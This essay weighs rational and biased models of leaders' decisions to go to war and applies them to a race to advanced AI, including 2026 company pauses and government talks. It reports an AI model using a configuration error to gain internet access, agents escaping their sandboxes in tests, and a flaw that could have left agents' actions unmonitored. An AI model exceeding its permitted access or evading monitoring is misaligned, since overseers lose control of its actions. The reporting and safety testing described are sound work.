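An outcome test measures what the invasion achieved. The decision to invade fails by a wide margin because Germany lost the war, millions of its people died, and foreign armies occupied the country.

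If the Soviet Union had collapsed in the autumn of 1941, as many British and American officials expected, the invasion would have achieved Hitler's strategic aim, although he would have made the same decision with the same information. A test of his decision process would give the same verdict in either case. But the process test also has a gap, because leaders can hold a credible theory and debate it freely without asking what will happen if they are wrong. Hitler's army was not ready for a long war. An expected-utility test would reveal that mistake, because it includes the harm from failure as well as the chance of success.

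Mann's standard covers more than outcomes, as his account of Rome shows. The Senate sometimes debated a war for a whole day, and Rome usually won in the end, so the Romans would do well on a test of either process or victory. Mann objects that senators discussed profit but not the lives that would be lost, and that war was less a choice for them than a habit of their institutions. His objection is partly to the senators' goals, since a senator who cared only about plunder could still have been instrumentally rational.

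Mann also counts losses that the people who chose war did not bear. Conquest often enriched rulers, settlers and merchants while doing little for most of their own people and ruining the conquered. These harms are a good reason to condemn such wars, but they don't show that the rulers miscalculated. A war that leaves both sides worse off doesn't show this either, because two rational governments in a prisoner's dilemma can both build missiles and end up worse off than if neither had. Mann's evidence is strongest where rulers failed by their own standards, as in Latin America.

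### Is there a credible theory for everything?

The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* objects that many theories meet Mearsheimer and Rosato's requirements, so meeting them proves little. A leader's theory doesn't have to be better than its competitors to meet them. If there are five credible theories, and each has an independent, even chance of supporting a policy, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent.

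Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that some theories and decisions do fail their test. They reject the domino theory, for instance, and four of their cases failed. They also deny counting only realism as credible, since their list includes several liberal theories. Their reply answers the charge that no decision could fail, but a longer list of credible theories makes the first half of the test easier to pass. Whether a decision passes then depends mostly on the second half, the requirement of free debate.

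Gluck finds little evidence of free debate in some of Mearsheimer and Rosato's cases. They say French leaders agreed after Munich to deter Germany and seek a Soviet alliance, but they don't describe how the leaders reached agreement. The prime minister, Édouard Daladier, may have forced the policy on his colleagues. In their account of American escalation in Vietnam, Mearsheimer and Rosato mention meetings between President Johnson and his advisers but say almost nothing about what was discussed, and the meetings alone don't show that anyone took objections seriously.

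The debate requirement can also exclude leaders who reason well alone. Roberts points out that Stalin took in outside briefings but deliberated mostly alone, while Brezhnev consulted the Politburo. He doubts that this makes Stalin's foreign policy less rational. He also questions the verdict on Iraq, because officials who believe strongly in a policy often try to shut down discussion, and this can be a rational way to get what they want. By this argument the officials were rational, but a state can still decide badly when its officials succeed in shutting down discussion.

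Yarhi-Milo's main complaint is that Mearsheimer and Rosato pass over the psychological evidence. They answer that psychologists rely on anecdotes and have no systematic evidence of mental shortcuts even in the most famous cases, such as Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. They add that people answering a survey for a small reward have less reason to think carefully than leaders deciding on war. They also say they found no sign of shortcuts or overwhelming emotion in their own ten cases.

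Yarhi-Milo replies that she and other scholars have studied thousands of documents and found that policymakers notice some signals, ignore others and fail to update their beliefs. She also cites a survey experiment on 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament. How credible they found an adversary's signals depended on their general views about foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

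Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that a survey can't show what happened in a particular cabinet, but their claim to have found no mental shortcuts is hard to accept. Japan's decision to go to war is one of their ten cases, and Tojo's remark about the soldiers already lost in China is the kind of evidence they say is missing, even if it doesn't prove that sunk costs caused the war.

Newer evidence also bears on whether debate corrects errors. In an experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy found that people favour retaliation when they rely on quick intuition but tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Taking time to think may therefore help even when group discussion doesn't.

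### How often do states that start wars win them?

Mann supports his argument with four counts of how wars turned out for the states that started them. The table lists draws as failures, as he does, because both sides suffer losses in a war that neither wins.

| Count | Wars covered | Won by the initiator |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Singer (1970) | 1816–1965 | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Reiter and Stam (2002) | 1816–1988 | 56 of 103 (54%) |
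| Richard Ned Lebow (2010) | 1648–2003, rising and great powers | 46 of 97 (47%) |
| White (1990) | Twentieth century | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The first count appears to support the view that leaders decide rationally largely because it includes wars in which major powers attacked minor ones. The attackers won 17 of those 18 wars. In the other wars, initiators won 17 of 31, or 55 per cent. When major powers fought each other, the initiator won three times and lost five.

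Initiators can also win a war without achieving their political goals. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, reports that initiators since 1648 have won about half their wars but achieved those goals in only about a quarter. Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators won more than 70 per cent of wars before 1900 but only about a third since 1945.

Mann asks who would start a war at even odds. The answer depends on the alternative to war. In this article's first example, war at even odds was worth 25, so fighting was a mistake when the neighbour offered 40, but it would have been right if the neighbour had offered nothing.

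The record since 1945 is harder to defend. With a one-in-three chance of victory, war in that example is worth nothing, so the leader should accept any settlement worth more than zero. Leaders could also have learned from earlier failures. Lebow explains that nationalism has made conquered peoples harder to control, and that cheap weapons and foreign help have strengthened weaker opponents. A leader who still relied on nineteenth-century odds would have been badly overconfident. But the average can't show what a particular leader believed, or whether they had good reason to expect better odds.

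Lebow looked more directly for errors of judgement. He studied 88 wars and interventions since 1945 together and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them, or about 65. He argues that leaders often ignored information they already had. He accepts that some errors became visible only afterwards, so hindsight may have inflated the count.

### Disputes that never became wars

Mann himself notes that states settle most disputes by negotiation or leave them unresolved. A list of wars omits these disputes, so it makes leaders look worse at making decisions than they are.

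Suppose leaders seriously misjudge 100 out of 1,000 disputes, and 30 of those 100 end in war. Of the 900 disputes they judge well, only ten end in war. Leaders would then have misjudged 30 of the 40 disputes that ended in war, or 75 per cent, which is close to Lebow's figure, even though they judged 90 per cent of all disputes well. Mearsheimer and Rosato could therefore be right about most decisions even if Mann is right about most wars.

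In this example, misjudgement still raises the chance of war from about 1 to 30 per cent, but a researcher who saw only the 40 wars could not know that. If leaders had also misjudged three-quarters of the disputes they settled, misjudgement would make war no more likely. To measure its effect, researchers have to examine peaceful settlements as closely as wars.

Settled disputes also affect the success rates of initiators. Mann notes that the Inca usually gained the submission of other peoples by threatening them, and those successes don't count as victories because nobody fought. Suppose strong states make demands in 100 disputes where they would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and in 100 where they would have a 50 per cent chance. The other side gives in 90 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, and the rest fight. The strong states would win 49 of 90 wars, or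 54 per cent, but they would get what they wanted in about 80 per cent of all the disputes. Initiators can therefore win only about half their wars even if their threats usually work.

Some misjudgements also keep the peace. Lebow points out that leaders may hold back because they overrate an enemy, but he studies only the errors that led to war. A list of wars leaves out errors that encouraged restraint, such as Kennedy's overestimate of how ready the Soviet missiles were in October 1962.

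## What do rational and biased models predict about a race to advanced AI?

In an AI race, states or companies compete to build more capable AI first, and each is under pressure to cut precautions. Their leaders face a choice much like the decision to go to war, because they weigh a prize against a disaster that would harm both sides, often knowing little about the rival's strength.

### Trading safety for speed

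Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the founding model of a race to advanced AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams try to build a very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

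A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams are rational, and the solution is an equilibrium.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the frontrunner is ahead by 0.3. If the frontrunner chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it only by going below s − 0.3. Winning this way would be worth about s − 0.3 to the second team, while letting the frontrunner win would be worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will hold back only if s is no higher than 0.3 ÷ e. With an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the frontrunner can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity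 of 0.5, that level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

### How knowledge can raise the danger

The table shows the chance of disaster when teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. The figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, applied to teams whose capability can be anything from 0 to 2.

| | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
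|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If neither of two teams knows how strong it or its rival is, each expects an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would raise that chance a little, but it would also endanger a victory the team might have had anyway, so both keep their precautions. A team that learns it is weak risks less by cutting precautions, because it will probably lose otherwise. A frontrunner that learns a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

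In this model, the race is always safest when competitors know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but only when enmity is low and cutting precautions affects who wins much more than skill does.

In 2013 it was plausible to assume that teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. AI companies now test their models constantly and publish many of the results, which puts them closer to the more dangerous cases. They can still keep unreleased models secret, however.

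### When a pause serves self-interest

Even at the highest enmity in that model, a disaster is only as bad as a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than that. It examines whether two rival states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields.

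Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later, though it would be faster if it raced. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other state does, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, both states lose C, which can be far more than 1.

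Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1.

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

B measures how much racing helps and equals 0.15 divided by the level of technological uncertainty. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is 0.1, so B is 1.5. Both states then race if a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state does best by copying the other, so either a joint race or a joint pause can last, and the result depends on trust.

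A large lead creates a different problem. If one state had an 88 per cent chance of winning and the harm from a disaster were between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state would pause whatever its rival did. The rival would race, because the pause would give it a chance to catch up.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both thresholds.

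These results show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but they depend on the generous assumption that a pause removes the whole risk of disaster. If a pause removed only part of the risk and slowed the state just as much, racing would look better.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but argue that the room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers, government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Much of this evidence concerns experts and the public, while the model depends on what heads of government believe. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that such measures may do little to bind a successor. The paper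 has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Adding bias

The model assumes that both states know how much harm a disaster would cause. The following numbers only illustrate what can happen when leaders are wrong about the odds.

Suppose a joint pause is worth 0.4 to each of two leaders, winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1. The risk of disaster is 20 per cent, and without a disaster each side has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth

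0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2,

so both leaders should prefer the pause. Now suppose each believes that the chance of winning is 75 per cent and the risk of disaster only 10 per cent. Each values racing at 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.575, and both race.

Neither error alone would make a leader prefer racing to pausing. A leader who was wrong only about the risk of disaster would value racing at 0.35 and pause, while one who was wrong only about the chance of winning would value it at 0.4 and be indifferent. An error of 25 percentage points about winning is not extreme, since the officials in Friedman's surveys were off by 33 points when they were 90 per cent sure.

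The difference between the two kinds of leader matters for verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Leaders who judge the odds correctly may still race because they fear cheating. Suppose a state that races in secret while its rival pauses has a 90 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster. Cheating is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52, more than the 0.4 the state would get if both paused. The rival gets 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.12, less than the 0.2 it would get by racing too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

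If inspectors catch the cheating early, the rival resumes the race and the side that cheated gets only 0.2. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below 37.5 per cent, so even imperfect inspections could sustain the agreement.

Even with perfect inspections, the two overconfident leaders would not sign an agreement to pause, because they value racing at 0.575 and a pause at only 0.4 when they are sure that nobody will cheat. One such leader is enough to prevent an agreement.

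Information about rivals can also have opposite effects on rational and overconfident leaders. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. But if the overconfident leaders learned that they were level, and lowered their estimates of their chance of winning from 75 to 50 per cent, they would value racing at only 0.35 and prefer the pause.

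### Rivals who may not be racing

A leader can also be wrong about whether the rival is racing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and many politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably four, and the United States was ahead.

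Neither kind of model, rational or biased, explains the missile gap by itself. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, the kind of bluff Fearon expects from a weak government. But the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, also gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the Army and Navy did. The United States corrected its estimates too late to prevent a build-up and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

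Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect a similar error about China. They see little sign in its public behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which could gain from a competitive policy just as the Air Force did. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

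Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme a state would want to hide. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has also announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan does not show what the Chinese government intends, and the claim that China is racing needs better support than it has received.

Such mistakes may be harder to correct than the missile gap was, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the software inside it is. Rendall and colleagues add that China may start to race if it sees the United States racing against it.

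In the illustration, a false alarm could start a race if penalties lower the value of racing against a paused rival from 0.52 to 0.3. Each leader then prefers to pause if the other does, but should race if they think the chance that the other is racing is above about 24 per cent. A modest exaggeration of that chance, such as from 10 to 30 per cent, could therefore cause a race that neither side wants.

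NonZero's July 2026 essay *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* argues that people also misread rivals because they notice the domestic pressures on their own politicians but underestimate those on foreign leaders. Americans may therefore expect Xi Jinping to pursue China's interests calmly when he sometimes has to satisfy nationalists at home. The essay imagines that terrorists use AI to shut down part of the American power grid and that a president blames China and retaliates. Two experts replied to an earlier version that Washington would examine the evidence first. The essay calls this faith in leaders "rational actorism", but admits that the theory grew out of just those two replies.

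### Prestige, old age and money

Leaders who judge the odds correctly may still race because they want prestige as well as safety and power. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he told a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If prestige raised the value of winning from 1 to 1.6 in the illustration, racing would be worth 0.44, slightly more than the pause. Prestige is also hard to share, like other kinds of status.

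Some writers on AI safety claim that ageing leaders have a personal reason to develop advanced AI quickly. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. If advanced AI would soon produce medicine that greatly lengthens life, a long pause in development could mean they die before they can benefit.

Suppose an 80-year-old leader has a 6 per cent chance of dying each year. During a five-year pause, the leader would have a 27 per cent chance of dying before the medicine arrived. A race with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone would give this leader better odds of survival, as long as it otherwise produced the medicine at once. A 40-year-old with a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of death would face only a 1 per cent risk from the pause. The leader's interests would differ from those of most citizens, as in Jackson and Morelli's model of war, even if the leader judged the odds correctly.

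The claim holds only if life-extending medicine arrives very soon after advanced AI and leaders care far more about their own survival than about their families or their place in history. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. The conversation shows some interest in longer life, but there is no public evidence that this interest has affected any leader's AI policy.

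Financial interests are easier to observe, but they don't all favour speed. Nvidia sells the chips that new models need, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks slowing down could suit the companies that build the models. Each new model costs far more than the last, so investors could see a clearer path to profit if the companies spent less on racing.

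### The companies' pauses

Rational AI companies with close rivals would be reluctant to slow down much alone but willing to accept a rule that binds everyone. AI companies' behaviour in 2026 mostly fits this prediction.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

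Companies' voluntary pauses were short. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

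On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it.

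OpenAI's 11-day pause in training looks like a response to evidence, since it followed an incident that showed weaknesses in the company's controls. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the pause was long enough. In an earlier review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

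The warnings suggest that company heads see the danger and race anyway. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control. But company heads could still be overconfident about their own teams. If each believes their team is the most careful, each has a reason to stay in front while warning about the race. They can't all be right, but outsiders don't know how they privately compare their safeguards with their rivals'.

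A call for restraint also requires little sacrifice, so it reveals less than a delay does. Even the cost of Anthropic's delay is uncertain. The company had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, and their price rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. But a broker gave the shares a favourable rating that day and they entered a major index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

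Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to develop the next one. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article. A rational company that fears being undercut should want such a law. OpenAI similarly argues for common standards, so that careful companies do not lose to reckless ones.

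David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with the rules and small ones can't. This explanation also treats Amodei as rational, but with a less admirable goal. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies whose models are the most powerful or close to it. He leaves the exact threshold to a regulator, so it is too early to say how many small companies the rules would affect.

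The companies may need a law to slow down together, even if they trust each other. UA.News points out that competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

### What governments agreed to

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan reports that by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In mid-September, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, had identified the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump.

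The United States and China moved a little further toward cooperation on AI. In late September they agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes his speech.

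Rational models would predict that the two countries agree on a channel for warnings before they agree to limit training. Both would lose from a war that began with a misunderstood AI accident, and a channel for warnings would not slow their AI development, whereas limits on training would. Neither government has accepted any such limits.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control. But VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Without a written agreement or inspections, each side has to rely on the other's word.

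At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. He sounds like the leader in the illustration who puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent instead of 20, but his optimism doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows the true risk and he may have wanted to sound confident in front of a rival.

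### Where both models fit

The lack of binding limits fits both explanations. Governments may want a joint pause but fear that the other side would cheat, or they may think they can win and that the danger is small. They keep racing in both cases, and their public statements do little to show the real reason.

Evidence from the companies is somewhat better. Several of their leaders have said they would accept limits if their competitors had to as well, so fear of rivals explains their behaviour better than a belief that racing is safe. The leaders may be less willing once a law sets exact limits.

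An offer of a joint pause with strong inspections would be a better test for governments. A leader who races only out of fear should accept it, while one who expects to win safely should refuse. Refusal would not prove bias, because a leader who wants the prestige of being first might also refuse. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly made such an offer.

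## How should forecasts and rules for AI allow for the way leaders decide?

Outsiders still don't know whether fear or overconfidence keeps governments in the AI race. Anyone who forecasts what those governments will do, or writes rules for them, has to allow for both. The accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of which methods to trust.

### Game theorists and role-players

In 1999, when New Zealand was splitting up its state electricity generator, managers at a rival company, Contact Energy, played the parts of their new competitors in a series of trading simulations to learn how those companies would behave. The managers ignored the result because it contradicted what they believed about the market. One of them later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened.

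In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tells this story and then tests the method. Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute and a strike by American football players. For each one, participants tried to pick the actual outcome from a short list. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and people with no special knowledge made 207 using their own judgement. Other participants, mostly students, role-played the disputes in groups, often for up to an hour, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

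| Share of forecasts that were correct | Chance | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six conflicts (2002) | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| The same, without the drug company | 28% | 27% | 28% | 61% |
| Eight conflicts (2005) | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists' lead over chance came almost entirely from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of the company's products. They were right 84 per cent of the time in that case, where the board faced no opponent. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong pointed out in a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), that they did no better than chance in the five conflicts where two sides dealt with each other. Assuming self-interest seems to have worked well only when there was no other side to respond.

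Other researchers objected that some kinds of conflict may suit game theorists better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore dropped the drug company conflict and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. In one, from 1975, Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam that was holding back the Euphrates, and Syria agreed to release more water. Game theorists predicted this outcome 75 per cent of the time and role-players 90 per cent. But no game theorist correctly predicted how a takeover battle between two telephone companies would end.

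These results don't refute rational models of conflict. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green drew up most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended. He also found no evidence that the game theorists had built any formal models. Students who knew some game theory rated the theorists' explanations from the first study for signs of applying it, and gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10. Green therefore tested something closer to the opinion a government gets when it asks an expert. Asking a more experienced expert did not help, since game theorists with less than five years' experience were right slightly more often than the others.

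Role-players respond to each threat or offer as it comes, while someone forecasting alone has to imagine the whole exchange. Repeating the exercise with several groups also helps. The most common result among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists' most common answer. Few people expect role-players to do better. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, the typical guess was that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent of the time.

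### A model that was right 90 per cent of the time?

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built formal models, and the CIA used one of them. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes how this older model works. Experts supply three numbers for every person or group with a stake in an issue: the position it is taking, the influence it could have, and how much it cares about the issue (salience). The model then takes these players in pairs and calculates whether each would gain by challenging the other.

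Suppose A is thinking of challenging B. B resists with a probability S, equal to its salience, and A then wins with a probability P. If B doesn't resist, A gets its way. The challenge is therefore worth

S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to A, losing is worth −50, leaving B alone is worth 20, and P is 0.4. If B's salience is 0.5, a challenge is worth 55, so A should make it. If B's salience is 0.9, a challenge is worth 19, so A should leave B alone.

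Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, reported that Bueno de Mesquita's model was accurate about 90 per cent of the time across more than 1,700 cases. He told the Hoover Institution that the agency made the forecasts before the events, which rules out hindsight. But Bueno de Mesquita admits that most of the reports don't describe how accuracy was measured. Green objected that the analysts who supplied the numbers were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts, who usually got only the general direction right.

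That would be a real advantage, but Feder was not a detached judge. He had used the model well over a thousand times, according to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*. A high score can also mean the questions were easy. If 85 per cent of disputes end with no change in policy, someone who always predicts no change will be right 85 per cent of the time.

In a more open test, researchers applied the model to European Union decisions, and it did much worse. One of them, Achen, found that a simple weighted average did as well as or better than any of the complex models. For example, if three governments want to spend 20, 60 and 90, and their influence and the issue's salience to them give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted spending is 46. Bueno de Mesquita answers that he designed his model for disputes in which players can threaten each other, which are rare in the European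 Union. He also reports that a newer version, in which players learn whether their opponents are hawks or doves, beat its competitors in most tests on the same data.

Talks on AI between a few rivals who can threaten each other are closer to what he had in mind. Even so, a forecaster should check whether a complex model of such talks predicts better than the simple average.

### Acting out an AI race

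Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Players form four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results.

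In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in almost every game. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down, and that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

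Much of this is what Fearon and Powell would expect of rational players who face a rapid shift in power and can't rely on promises. But the games are weak evidence about how often it would happen. The findings come from three facilitators' reflections, not from a count of results. The game is mainly meant to teach, including about catastrophic risks, and its rules put the teams in something like a race from the start. Green could compare his role-players' decisions with what really happened, but nobody can yet do that for a race to superintelligence.

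In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

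The models bluffed, and threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Adding a deadline cut Claude Sonnet 4's win rate from 100% to a third and raised GPT-5.2's from zero to three-quarters.

It would be a mistake to treat these games as forecasts of what presidents would do. The models faced no real consequences, and every game ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. Payne warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what they know of human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The Cuban missile crisis is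 another check, since a forecaster who relied on Payne's models would not have expected Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles or Kennedy to secretly give up his own in Turkey, as they did.

Payne's games are better evidence about AI systems that might one day advise leaders. If a deadline can make a passive model aggressive, officials need to know this before they ask it about a crisis.

### Giving weight to both models

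A forecaster who doesn't know whether leaders are rational can still estimate the probability of a decision. The forecaster can make one forecast assuming that leaders judge the odds correctly and another assuming that they don't, then average the two, weighting each by how likely its assumption is. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to pause the development of superintelligence for a year. In the earlier illustration, leaders who judge the odds correctly will keep such an agreement if inspectors have more than a 37.5 per cent chance of catching a cheat early. If a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that the inspections are that good, the agreement has an 80 per cent chance of being kept under the rational model. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent with weaker inspections.

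In the biased model, at least one leader is overconfident enough to prefer racing even if nobody cheats. The agreement could still survive, because allies or a legislature might hold the leader to it. Suppose the forecaster gives the agreement a 30 per cent chance of surviving with strong inspections and 20 per cent with weak ones.

If R is the rational model's forecast, B the biased model's and w the weight on the biased model, the chance that the agreement holds is

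(1 − w) × R + w × B.

| Weight on the biased model | Weak inspections | Strong inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% |
| 80% | 22% | 40% |

A forecaster who mostly trusts the model of rational leaders will estimate that strong inspections raise the chance of success by 42 percentage points, but one who mostly trusts the model of biased leaders will estimate only 18. People who disagree about the value of inspections may do so because they disagree about how leaders decide.

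The weight is hard to choose. The surveys of past wars help little, because they reach opposite conclusions and their samples are skewed. It is also easy to set the weight too low. If each of two leaders has a 30 per cent chance of being badly overconfident, and the chances are independent, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one of them is. If they share the same bias, so that both are overconfident or neither is, the chance is 30 per cent.

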